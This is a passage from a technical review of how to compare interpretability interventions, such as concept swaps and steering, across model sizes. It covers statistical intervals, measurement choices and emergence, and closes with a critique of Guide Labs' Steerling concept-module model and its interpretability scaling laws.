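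The textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small tests. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, it contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. When every attempt fails, it shrinks to a single point, as if 15 failures proved that success was impossible. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

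[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96.

| Model | Successful swaps | Rate | 95% Wilson interval | Share of all 90 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 0 of 7 | 0% | 0–35% | 0% |
| GPT-2 355M | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–20% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3 of 8 | 38% | 14–69% | 3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11 of 28 | 39% | 24–58% | 12% |
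| Qwen3 1.7B base | 18 of 37 | 49% | 33–64% | 20% |

The three Qwen3 intervals overlap heavily. Based on the intervals for the 0.6B and 1.7B models, the larger model's true rate could be anywhere from 34 points lower than the smaller model's to 32 points higher. The data therefore don't rule out an effect of size within Qwen3, but any effect is too small for this test to detect. Detecting a difference between true rates of 38% and 49% four times out of five would take about 315 attempts on each model.

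Overlapping intervals don't always mean that a difference is due to chance, though. The intervals for GPT-2 355M and Qwen3 0.6B overlap between 14% and 20%. But if both had the same true rate, the probability that all three successes in their 23 attempts would fall among Qwen's eight is

8/23 × 7/22 × 6/21 ≈ 3%.

A direct test of the difference is more informative than a comparison of two intervals.

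A comparison can be more informative if both models face the same questions. With 50 questions each, Claude Haiku 4.5's 54% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 70% would be 27 and 35 successes, with intervals of 40–67% and 56–81%. Treated as separate samples, these results are compatible with no difference between the models. But if both models had the same swaps, and all 27 that worked in Haiku also worked in Sonnet, the models would differ on eight questions, always in Sonnet's favour. Chance would produce a split at least that one-sided less than 1% of the time. If 11 swaps worked only in Sonnet and three only in Haiku, the totals would be the same, but the probability would be about 6%. Publishing the result for each question would show which case applies.

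These calculations treat the attempts as independent. Bowyer and colleagues warn that related questions, such as several about one passage of text, carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Anthropic's test of reusable concepts had 48 swaps per category but only four concepts, so each concept took part in 24 swaps, and a poor direction for one concept could make half of the category's swaps fail.

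Testing a model on more questions also can't remove the luck of a single training run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that small models trained on addition with different random seeds fell into separate clusters of good and bad performance, even on a continuous measure. Suppose swaps work well in 30% of training runs at a small size and 60% at a large size. With one run of each, the small model would look better 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4), and the two would look alike 46% of the time. Developers usually release one model per size, so outsiders can rarely check how much results vary between runs.

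### The denominator

Among questions that the model answered correctly, a swap redirected the answer at almost the same rate in Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, 38% and 39%. Across all 90 questions, the smaller model both answered correctly and responded to the swap 3% of the time, compared with 12% for the larger one. This rate rose almost entirely because the larger model answered 28 questions correctly and the smaller one answered eight.

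For a study of how cleanly a model represents concepts, the rate among correct answers is more relevant. But it compares different questions, because a larger model can usually answer harder ones. Take an invented example:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps on easy questions | 5 of 10 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Swaps on hard questions | none answered correctly | 9 of 30 (30%) |
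| All correctly answered questions | 5 of 10 (50%) | 17 of 40 (43%) |

The large model has the lower overall success rate even though swaps work better in it on every question that both models can answer. Comparing the models only on those questions would fix this, but there may be too few of them. In the test of five small models, there was no question that all five answered correctly.

Filtering the outputs creates a similar problem. When Nanda's team tested steering on Qwen 3.6 27B, they counted how often the model recognised a pun, a rhyme or a hint of wordplay, but only among answers that were coherent and on topic. This helps to separate the loss of a concept from general damage, but it could hide that damage when models of different sizes are compared. If steering leaves 40 of 100 answers coherent in a small model and 30 of those show the intended change, the success rate is 75%. If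 a larger model gives 90 coherent answers and 60 of those show the change, its rate is 67%. Out of all 100 attempts, the small model's rate is 30% and the larger model's is 60%.

### Ceilings and units

Suppose steering raises the share of refusals from 50% to 60% in one model and from 90% to 95% in another. The first change is larger in percentage points, but the second halves the number of failures. A common alternative to percentage points is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate. On this scale, the first change is 0.41 and the second is 0.75, so the second is larger.

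For a choice between two answers, log-odds has a direct connection to what happens inside the model. If the model gives the answers scores a and b, the probability of the first answer is

p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ),

so ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b. An intervention that adds a fixed amount to the gap between the scores always changes the log-odds by that amount, whatever the starting probability. The change in percentage points gets smaller near 0% and 100%.

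This could account for much of the drop in steering's peak effect that Ali and colleagues found between the 7B and 13B Llama 2 models, from about 21 percentage points to 9. If the starting refusal rates had been 70% and 88%, steering would have raised them to 91% and 97%, an increase of about 1.5 in log-odds for each model. These starting rates are invented, so the example shows only that the effect in points could shrink without the larger model responding less to steering.

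Log-odds need to be calculated for each question before averaging. If a model has a 50% chance of refusing each question, adding 1 to the log-odds raises the average refusal rate to 73%. If it has a 1% chance on half the questions and 99% on the other half, the average also starts at 50%, but the same change raises it by only about one point. Log-odds are also infinite at 0% and 100%, so they are a poor choice for very small tests. Someone who wants to know how many harmful answers will reach users needs the percentages.

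### Trends created by the success criterion

An all-or-nothing criterion can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about "emergent abilities", which seem to be absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. They assume that a model's loss on each token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N:

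loss = (N/c)^α, with α below 0.

The probability of getting one token right is then e^(−loss). If an answer has L tokens and the test requires all of them to be right, the probability of success is roughly this probability to the power L. The table shows the results for five-token answers, with a loss that halves with every tenfold increase in model size.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Each token right | All five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
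|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The share of correct tokens rises quickly at first and then more slowly, while the share of fully correct answers starts near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes that sharp rise look even more abrupt. With 30 questions, the smallest model would have a 57% chance of getting none right and so seeming to lack the ability altogether.

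Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. The apparent jump disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. It also disappeared when they still required the whole answer to be right but used many more questions, which showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. In a large collection of benchmarks, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They also created a jump on purpose by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff.

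Concept swaps have such a cutoff too, because a swap usually counts as a success only if the new answer becomes the model's top prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, in general, a score that rises steadily with the logarithm of model size can produce a jump from 0 to 1 when it crosses a threshold. In practice, the score varies between questions, which makes the jump more gradual. Suppose the new answer's average lead over the old one after a swap is −2, −1, 0 and 1 in four successively larger models, with a standard deviation of 1 across questions. The success rates would be 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. The average lead grows by 1 each time, but the success rate grows by 14, 34 and 34 percentage points.

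GPT-2's success rate of zero could therefore hide a partial effect. A near miss is less likely, because GPT-2 also scored zero on the test's looser criterion, which counted a swap as successful if the new answer was among the top five. But that criterion is still a cutoff and could miss a smaller effect. The change in the new answer's log-probability would show whether the swaps had any effect.

Several replies argue that changing the measure doesn't remove every jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which popularised the term, had earlier warned that strict scoring can hide gradual progress, but added that this doesn't explain why abilities emerge or predict where they will. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks that still show jumps under continuous measures, such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation. It also criticises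 the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a score of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On four difficult exam and mathematics tests, all three models stayed near chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. On the two exam tests, they also measured the probability of the correct answer, which varies continuously, and found that the threshold remained.

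Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that real emergent abilities remain possible. For interventions, reporting a graded measure alongside the success rate would show whether a jump comes from the model's response or only from the criterion for success. The success rate would still matter, because a user sees the model's answer and not how close it came to giving another.

### Strength, tuning and difficulty

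In steering, the dose of an intervention is the strength of the added vector. For a swap, the dose also depends on how many layers and token positions are swapped. The same settings may give different doses in two models. The website Neuronpedia reports that swaps easily overshoot in smaller models, where getting the desired result required swapping at fewer layers.

Researchers can match the strength of edits across models in more than one way, and the choice can determine which model looks better. The invented results below give the size of each edit relative to the length of the activation, the measure Bhalla and colleagues use.

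| Relative size of edit | Small model: success | Small model: coherent text | Large model: success | Large model: coherent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 98% | 8% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 30% | 97% |
| 20% | 40% | 45% | 65% | 90% |

With an edit of 10%, steering works better in the small model. When the strength is set so that 90% of the text stays coherent, it works better in the large model, with a success rate of 65% against 50%. The first comparison measures how sensitive a model is to edits, while the second measures how much control someone can have with a tolerable loss of coherence. Reporting results across the full range of edit strengths for each model lets readers make both comparisons.

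*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda's full commentary on the Jacobian lens, describes a version of the second approach. For every prompt and steering vector, his team raised the strength until the model stopped being coherent, then used the largest value at which it still was. This adjusts the strength well to each case but requires a separate search each time, so researchers must put the same effort into every model for the comparison to be fair. If they develop a method on the large model and apply its settings to the small one, the difference in success rates will partly reflect which model the settings were tuned on.

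Searching more options also raises the best result by chance. If a steering vector with no effect were tested at every layer, with a typical random error of 3 points per measurement, the best of 32 independent layers would show a gain of about 6 points and the best of 80 about 7. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still favours deeper models. Researchers can remove this inflation by choosing the layer on one set of questions and measuring success on another.

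The quality of the tool can also vary with model size. Computing a Jacobian lens takes one backward pass per entry of the activation vector for each text sample, so researchers are likely to use fewer samples for larger models. Using fewer samples may make little difference, since Nanda points out that ten samples worked almost as well as 1,000 in Anthropic's tests. Model size matters more for sparse autoencoders, because a dictionary with the same number of features probably covers less of a larger model.

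Task difficulty is harder to match. Nanda recommends choosing questions at an appropriate level for each model, but then the models face different questions. The best available option may be to run one test on shared questions and another on questions that each model answers correctly about equally often. If swaps work better in the larger model on both tests, question difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference.

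### Model family and training date

Adding more questions can't separate the effect of size from the other differences between GPT-2 and Qwen3. Differences between model families at one size can exceed the effect of size within a family. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found this for DoLa, a method meant to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. DoLa's developers had tested it on the first Llama family.

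Da Silva and colleagues searched for the best settings for each model and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Family | Accuracy without → with DoLa, 7–8 billion parameters | Accuracy without → with DoLa, 70–72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 26% → 32% | not tested |
| Llama 2 | 29% → 29% | 37% → 34% |
| Llama 3 | 32% → 32% | 35% → 35% |
| Qwen 2 | 39% → 37% | 44% → 39% |

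DoLa produced a gain of 6 points in Llama 1 7B and a loss of 3 points in Llama 2 70B. Two thirds of that 9-point drop appears between the two 7B models, so the comparison doesn't establish that DoLa fails in large models. Within families, the effect was 3 points worse in the larger model than in the smaller one for Llama 2 and Qwen 2, and zero in both Llama 3 models.

Training date also complicates the comparison, because newer models of a given size have usually been trained on more text. Experiments by Du and colleagues suggest a way to deal with this. They trained more than 30 models with the same architecture and tokenizer on different amounts of the same data. Models with equal loss did about equally well on tests of ability, whatever their size. Researchers could repeat the swap tests on such models. If a small model with long training and a larger one with short training had the same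 loss but different success rates, parameter count would matter in its own right. If their rates matched, differences between larger and smaller models would mostly reflect how well they were trained. This approach works only within a model family, since losses aren't comparable across different data or tokenizers.

### Which method to develop and which to rely on

In a hypothetical study, researchers compare two methods for stopping a model from giving dangerous instructions. Method A is a mature steering technique, and Method B is a new form of concept swap. The researchers test both on three models from one family, using 400 requests per model, 100 from each of four categories.

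| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 1 billion parameters | 92% | 40% |
| Success at 8 billion | 90% | 60% |
| Success at 64 billion | 88% | 80% |
| The four categories at 64 billion | 91%, 90%, 87%, 84% | 95%, 95%, 95%, 35% |

A research group deciding what to develop has more reason to choose B. It gains 20 points with each eightfold increase in size, while A loses 2. The conclusion is the same in log-odds, where B gains 0.8 and then 1.0 while A loses about 0.2 each time. If the log-odds changes continued for one more step, B would reach about 91% and A would fall to about 85%. Three sizes aren't enough to show that these trends will continue (see the section on when a trend counts as a scaling law), but the results so far are a reason to test B at the next size.

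An analogy from an online discussion among alignment researchers supports this way of choosing. One participant had heard that more interpretability techniques work on larger language models. Another doubted it and was inclined to bet that larger models are harder to interpret, even apart from having more abilities to study. A third compared models to cliffs. Suppose large cliffs matter more and climbing tools grip them better, but small cliffs are still easier because their routes are shorter and less technical. Someone who wants equipment for large cliffs should test it on large cliffs, even if no test climb reaches the top.

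The analogy answers the doubt by separating how well a tool works from how hard the whole job is. A swap could work more reliably in a larger model even as that model becomes harder to explain completely. So the difficulty of understanding large models overall isn't a reason to develop tools only on small ones.

But the analogy assumes that interpretability tools work better on larger models, which is the point in dispute. The evidence on steering is mixed, and scores for explanations of single neurons fell as models grew. Small models are also easier to test on, because experiments take less compute and researchers can train a model several times or check an explanation more thoroughly. Another participant in the discussion thought interpretability works best within a range of capability, with problems both below and above it. If so, results that improve with size among small models could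 get worse among larger ones.

A is the better choice for a company that has to protect the 64-billion-parameter model now. B's steep improvement doesn't help current users, and although B succeeds 80% of the time on average, it fails 65% of the time in one of the four categories. It beats A in the other three, but anyone who wants dangerous instructions can choose the fourth. A may not be good enough either. If its failures were independent between attempts, a person who tried five requests would have a 47% chance of getting past it at least once (1 − 0.88⁵).

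*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated Anthropic's swap tests on looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times. Swaps of numbers failed in all 48 attempts, under every condition and in both looped models. If swaps in the other three categories had each worked 36 times out of 48, the overall success rate would still have been 56%, despite the complete failure on numbers.

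Averages can also hide effects in the wrong direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but they often had the opposite effect on individual examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that vectors also work poorly when the prompt differs from those used to derive them. If steering raises the chance of refusal by 30 points on 60% of harmful requests and lowers it by 20 points on the other 40%, the average gain is 10 points, even though the model has become less safe on that 40%.

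Ruling out rare failures takes far more tests than comparing averages. If a safeguard passes all 100 tests, the Wilson interval for its failure rate still extends to 3.7%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 380 tests without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,800. Even then, the result applies only to the model tested and to requests like those in the test.

Combining methods can help. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda argued for a portfolio of techniques that each add some confidence that a system is safe. If method A fails on 12% of requests and method B on 20%, and their failures are independent, both will fail on 2.4% of requests. But if B fails on every request where A fails, adding B doesn't help. Finding the combined failure rate therefore requires testing the two together.

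A method can also be useful when its success rate is too low for it to serve as a safeguard. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to miss some important concepts and raise many false alarms, but considers it valuable for suggesting explanations of a model's odd behaviour, which investigators can then check by other means.

### What a fair comparison reports

A comparison of success rates between model sizes should include:

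- the number of successes and attempts for each model, with an interval for the difference and, if possible, the result for every question;
- the rate among correctly answered questions, among all questions and among questions that every model answered correctly;
- the rate without any intervention, and the rate with a control such as a random direction of the same length;
- a graded measure of the change, such as the log-probability of the new answer, next to the share of successes;
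- success and side effects at several strengths, with the size of each edit relative to the activation and the layers and token positions affected;
- the number of layers, strengths and other settings that researchers tried on each model, with the final results measured on fresh questions;
- the data used to build the probe, lens or dictionary for each model, and its accuracy there;
- each model's family, parameter count, training tokens, release date and any training to follow instructions, as well as the number of training runs at each size;
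- results for each category of concept, including the worst one, and the share of attempts that had the opposite of the intended effect.

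## Models trained to be interpretable

The strongest published claim that concepts become cleaner with scale is in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from Guide Labs, a company that builds its models around labelled concepts. All four of the report's measures of interpretability improved as training compute grew. But the models are trained directly to improve most of these measures, the measure of separation doesn't compare individual concepts, and none of them tests whether interventions work better in larger models.

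### The concept module

The report's main model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. It learns to fill in masked tokens and generates text in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly from left to right. Guide Labs also trained smaller diffusion models, as well as autoregressive models, which predict the next token.

The company first needed text labelled with concepts. It had an existing language model, Mistral Small 3.1, write tags for 44 million short passages. It then grouped similar tags, had Mistral name the groups, and merged near-duplicates. The resulting library has 33,732 concepts, such as "Investing and Capital Markets". A smaller network learned to assign these labels and applied them to the training text, about 11 billion passages. Each label indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which word. Many labels fit their passages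 only loosely. When Mistral rated labels on new passages from 1 (concept absent) to 5 (concept central), the average was 2.94.

The concept module sits between the model's last layer and its output matrix. It takes the final activation h and gives each labelled concept i a strength k_i between 0 and 1. It does the same for 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which have no labels and which the model discovers during training. Every concept also has a learned vector, K_i for the labelled ones and U_j for the unknown ones. The module then splits the activation into three parts:

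k̂ = Σ k_i K_i, û = Σ u_j U_j, ε = h − k̂ − û.

The residual ε is whatever the concepts leave out. Since the output matrix is linear, the score of any token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the token's row in the output matrix. If "investing" has strength 0.8 and its vector gives 5 when multiplied with the row for "stock", the concept adds 4 to the score of "stock".

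This split is exact, but only because ε is defined as the remainder. One could split the final activation of an ordinary model just as exactly, for example into the entries of a sparse autoencoder plus its reconstruction error. The split is informative if the labels describe their vectors accurately and the residual is small. It also covers only the last step of the computation, not how the 32 layers before it compute h, and Guide Labs does not claim that the whole model is understandable.

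*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the company's model that had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts. In a later test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing the residual lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, from about 36% to 31%, which is why Steerling has a residual.

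### What training rewards and what the metrics measure

Training minimises the sum of the ordinary language-modelling loss and three other losses, each of which corresponds to one of the company's measures of interpretability.

The concept loss rewards the module for detecting labelled concepts. The probability that concept c occurs at least once in a passage is

p_c = 1 − Π (1 − k_(c,t)),

where the product runs over the tokens t. Strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 on two tokens, for instance, give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The loss compares this probability with the label y_c, which is 1 or 0:

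concept loss = −Σ [y_c ln p_c + (1 − y_c) ln(1 − p_c)].

This loss is hard to interpret without a baseline, because nearly all concepts are absent from any one passage and a module can score low without detecting any. In one test, the labelling network assigned about eight concepts per passage. A module that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would have an average loss per concept of about 0.0022. The small models' losses are roughly 0.002 to 0.003, and Steerling's is 0.002. If these figures are averages over concepts, as their size suggests, they alone don't show that the module detects concepts well. Ismail and colleagues had used AUC (also called AUROC), which has a clear chance level, and by that measure detection stayed flat across model sizes.

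The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to account for whatever the labelled ones leave over:

reconstruction loss = average of ‖û − (h − k̂_true)‖²,

where k̂_true is computed from the labels instead of the predicted strengths. It shrinks the residual, which raises the metric called concept contribution:

contribution = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

This metric adds absolute values, so it can understate the residual. Suppose the labelled concepts add 10 to a token's score, the unknown ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1. The contribution is 19/20, or 95%, although half of the final score of 2 comes from the residual. The metric also counts the unknown concepts as explained, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction passes through labelled concepts. It also depends on design choices. In a test at 1.5 billion parameters, storing the unknown vectors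 in full gave a contribution of about 90%, compared with 80% for the compressed form that Steerling uses.

The independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from repeating what the labelled ones already represent:

independence loss = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(B − 1)).

Here Φ and Ψ list k̂ and û for B tokens, with each entry's average subtracted, and d is the width of the model. The loss is zero if no entry of k̂ is correlated with any entry of û. Guide Labs uses the same quantity, on new text, as its metric of disentanglement. But this quantity only compares the labelled concepts as a group with the unknown concepts as a group. If the vectors for "French" and "formal tone" were nearly identical, both would be part of k̂, and the loss wouldn't measure the overlap. So it can't show whether larger models separate individual concepts better. RAVEL and the other tests in the section on separation address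 that question.

Known concept alignment is the only metric that training did not target directly in the small models. It multiplies a concept's vector by the output matrix to find the tokens that the concept promotes most. For the concept of academic and commercial publishing, these include "ISBN", "Publisher" and "Penguin". Mistral then rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens fit the concept's name and description. Mistral also wrote most of those names, so its ratings may reflect its own interpretation of them.

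A small study gives some support for the names. Eight people saw the words most typical of passages with a given concept and rated how well several names fitted those words. Across 34 concepts, Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of nearby concepts averaged 2.72 or less. The study did not test whether the model's vectors match the names.

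Training targets three of the metrics, but their improvement isn't meaningless, because the company measured them on held-out text and a larger model could have failed to meet the extra training objectives. Even so, a loss that training minimises usually falls with more compute, as the language-modelling loss does. If the larger model is easier to understand, it should also do better on tests that its training didn't target.

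### The compute law and its prediction for Steerling

Guide Labs fitted each metric m with the formula

m(C) = e ± A·C^(−β),

where C is training compute and e is a floor for metrics that should fall. For those that should rise, the sign is minus and e is a ceiling. For the independence loss of the diffusion models, the fit gives e = 0 and β = 0.216, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 39%.

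The table gives R² across checkpoints for each fit and compares the law's predictions for Steerling with the results. Steerling was pretrained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then went through a "mid-training" stage on another 150 billion. The company used the final model for its comparison with the prediction.

| Metric | R², autoregressive | R², diffusion | Predicted for Steerling | After pretraining | Final model |
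|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (low is good) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (low is good) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 2.19 | 1.91 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (high is good) | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.919 | 0.851 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (high is good) | 0.56 | 0.64 | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.77 |

All four metrics improved with compute in both kinds of model, but the law leaves between a quarter and a half of the variation unexplained. The company says the study covers three orders of magnitude of compute, but the models with a concept module that it used for these fits cover a factor of only about 31, from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 246 times as many as the largest of these models, so the prediction was ambitious.

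The predictions look close partly because some metrics had little room to change. The law gives a concept contribution of about 0.82 at the largest compute used for the fit. It predicted a rise to 0.919, but the final model reached 0.876, a little over half of the predicted improvement. This left the residual with a 12.4% share instead of the predicted 8.1%. For concept loss, the company reports an error of at most 0.0004, but that is a large part of the range that the small models covered.

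Steerling's independence loss was lower than predicted. However, the plateau, e, is very uncertain. Its 90% interval is 0 to 3.69, so the data are compatible with a law whose loss never falls as low as Steerling's did.

### Whether Steerling is a fair test of the law

A prediction from small models tests the effect of scale only if the large model is trained the same way. Steerling's training differed in several ways. The small models were trained only on web text, while Steerling was also trained on academic papers, mathematics and code. Its pretraining also used a different schedule for masking tokens and a weaker penalty on the residual.

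Mid-training removed some of these differences. It used the small models' uniform masking, their penalty on the residual, which drops ε 30% of the time instead of 10%, and their limit of 32 labelled and 128 unknown concepts per token. The final Steerling model is therefore a fairer comparison than the pretrained one in these respects.

Guide Labs also made changes that it had not made to the small models. It replaced the single independence loss with two terms, the second of which keeps the residual uncorrelated with the labelled concepts. It also added short phases of steering training, including a loss that pushes each concept towards the words typical of it. Known concept alignment measures something similar, so training had targeted all four metrics by the time Guide Labs evaluated the final model. The effect on alignment was small, a rise from 3.73 to 3.77.

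The company made these changes partly because separation had deteriorated. The independence loss stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the final third and peaked at about 2.7, above the predicted 2.19. Guide Labs blames two schedules. One raised the typical share of masked tokens from 20% to 80% over the run, which left the model little text to work with. The other increasingly gave the output matrix the module's own predictions instead of the true labels. Neither problem had appeared in the company's small-scale tests. The masking schedule also lowered Steerling's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak, although it had looked slightly better than uniform masking in a small model.

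The independence trend in the small models also depends on the last phase of their training. Before that phase, their losses ranged from about 30 to 80, and a straight-line fit against the logarithm of compute explained only 14% of the variation. Afterwards, the losses ranged from about 5 to 20, and the fit explained 80%. The last phase cut the small models' losses by a factor of three to ten, while Steerling's mid-training, which plays a similar role, cut its loss by only 19%. Differences like this make it hard to treat Steerling as one more point on the same curve. Steerling's loss was already lower than predicted before mid-training, at 1.91, but we can't tell how much of that is due to scale.

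### Whether width alone could lower the independence loss

The independence loss could fall in wider models even if the labelled and unknown concepts overlap as much as before. Suppose every entry of k̂ has variance 1, the entries are uncorrelated with each other, and û is an exact copy of k̂. The two parts are then completely redundant. Each entry is correlated only with its own copy, so ΨᵀΦ has d entries of about B − 1 and zeros elsewhere. The loss is

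d(B − 1)² / (d²(B − 1)) = (B − 1)/d.

If the width rises from 1,024 to 4,096, the loss falls to a quarter, although û is still a perfect copy.

In these models, û can't copy k̂ exactly, because the company saves parameters by building all the unknown vectors from 256 underlying directions. If û copied k̂ along 256 directions with variance 1, the loss would be 256(B − 1)/d², which falls sixteenfold between the same two widths. If the variance along those directions grew in proportion to the width, the loss wouldn't fall at all. The size of the effect therefore depends on how the vectors are spread across dimensions and how long they are. Halving both k̂ and û divides the loss by 16.

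There is some evidence that the formula isn't the whole explanation. Ismail and colleagues described a version of the loss that was not divided by d², so a perfect copy would have given a higher loss in wider models. They still found that independence improved with scale, but their loss also depends on the length of the vectors. A better measure would divide by the variation within each part, as linear CKA does, so that a perfect copy would get the maximum score at every width. It would still need the correction for chance described in the section on the argument from convergence.

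### Size and data separately

Compute doesn't distinguish a large model trained on little text from a small one trained on a lot. A model with 100 million parameters and 10 billion tokens takes about as much compute as one with 1 billion parameters and 1 billion tokens, so the compute law predicts the same values for both. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a post from August, therefore fits a joint law in parameters P and tokens D:

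m(P, D) = e ± (A_P·P^(−α) + A_D·D^(−β)).

R² is between 0.49 and 0.75 for compute alone and between 0.62 and 0.94 for the five-parameter formula. Some of this gain may come from the formula's added flexibility, since the compute-only version has three parameters. But it makes sense that models with equal compute would differ depending on how that compute was divided.

In the joint law, concept detection and separation improve mainly with model size, while alignment with human labels improves mainly with data. Guide Labs suggests that a larger model has more room for concepts and that more text clarifies what each one means. However, the improvement in separation could still come from the arithmetical effect of width, which would also appear in the fit as an effect of size.

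Steerling's own pretraining doesn't follow the pattern for data. Alignment rose to nearly 4 in the first third of the run, then declined to 3.73 even as the model processed hundreds of billions more tokens. The training schedules changed during the run, so the decline doesn't refute the joint law, but it does show that such settings can outweigh the benefit of more data.

The idea that wider models have more room for concepts also fits the way the company designed the comparison. Every model had the same library of 33,732 labelled concepts, which is about 33 per dimension in a model of width 1,024 but only about eight in Steerling, whose width is 4,096. After the last phase of training, each token could use at most 32 labelled concepts, whatever the model's size. The explanation requires the number of active concepts to grow more slowly than the width, and this design guarantees that for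 the labelled concepts.

Ordinary models have no such limit and may use extra capacity to represent more concepts, including rarer ones. In Steerling, a concept outside the library can appear only among the unknown concepts or in the residual. So even if models like Steerling represent a fixed list of concepts better as they grow, that would not show what happens to everything else a larger model learns.

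### Steering in Steerling

Steerling should be easy to steer, because researchers don't have to estimate a direction for a concept: the model already has a vector for it. To steer, Guide Labs adds this vector, scaled to length 1, to the activations at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. It sets the strength s separately for each concept c:

s = τ / max(e_c·W_y),

where e_c is the scaled vector, the maximum is over all tokens y and τ is the same for every concept. A single addition of any concept's vector then raises the score of its most strongly promoted token by the same amount, if the later layers leave the vector unchanged.

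The company tested 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral graded each text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for how well it was written. The combined score is the harmonic mean 2/(1/c + 1/q), where c and q are the average concept and writing grades over all texts.

| Method and model | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, late pretraining | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
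| Prompting, late pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, late pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

At the end of pretraining, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but damaged the text so much that steering's combined score was lower. Results for ordinary models were similar (see the section on steering). Roughly a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, did not become active in the module at any strength.

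Guide Labs attributes both problems to the model never having encountered added vectors during training. This is plausible given the design, because the vector K_c determines what a concept contributes to the output, while a separate network decides whether the concept is active. Pretraining did not ensure that this network would respond to K_c when it was added in an earlier layer, so the model can use a direction for output without reliably detecting it as input.

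Mid-training addressed this with about 400 million tokens of text that had concept labels on individual tokens instead of whole passages. In four short phases, the company added concept vectors during training and rewarded the model for activating the added concept in the module and for giving more probability to words typical of it. Steering then reached a combined score of 1.148, still slightly below the 1.156 that prompting had reached before mid-training. Mid-training also improved the model's general abilities, so prompting may have become more effective too.

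Part of the improvement came from further training alone. In a shorter experiment with a different data mixture, 10 billion tokens of further training raised the combined score from 1.020 to 1.088 without steering phases, and to 1.189 with them.

The combined score can also hide failures. If half of the texts expressed the concept perfectly but were unreadable, and the other half were perfectly fluent but didn't express it, both averages would be 1 and so would the combined score, although no text succeeded. When the company calculated the score for each text before averaging, steering scored 0.843 before mid-training and 0.963 after it.

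Pushing Steerling away from a concept can affect unrelated words, even though the model was trained to represent concepts explicitly. Subtracting the vector for academic and commercial publishing made "ISBN" and "Penguin" less likely but raised the scores of tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints", because their rows in the output matrix point partly in the opposite direction to the vector. Guide Labs corrected this by lowering only the scores of tokens that the concept promotes.

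These steering tests were run on only one model size, and the fitted laws don't include steering, so neither can show whether interventions become more reliable as such models grow.

### The cost, and what outside tests would have to show

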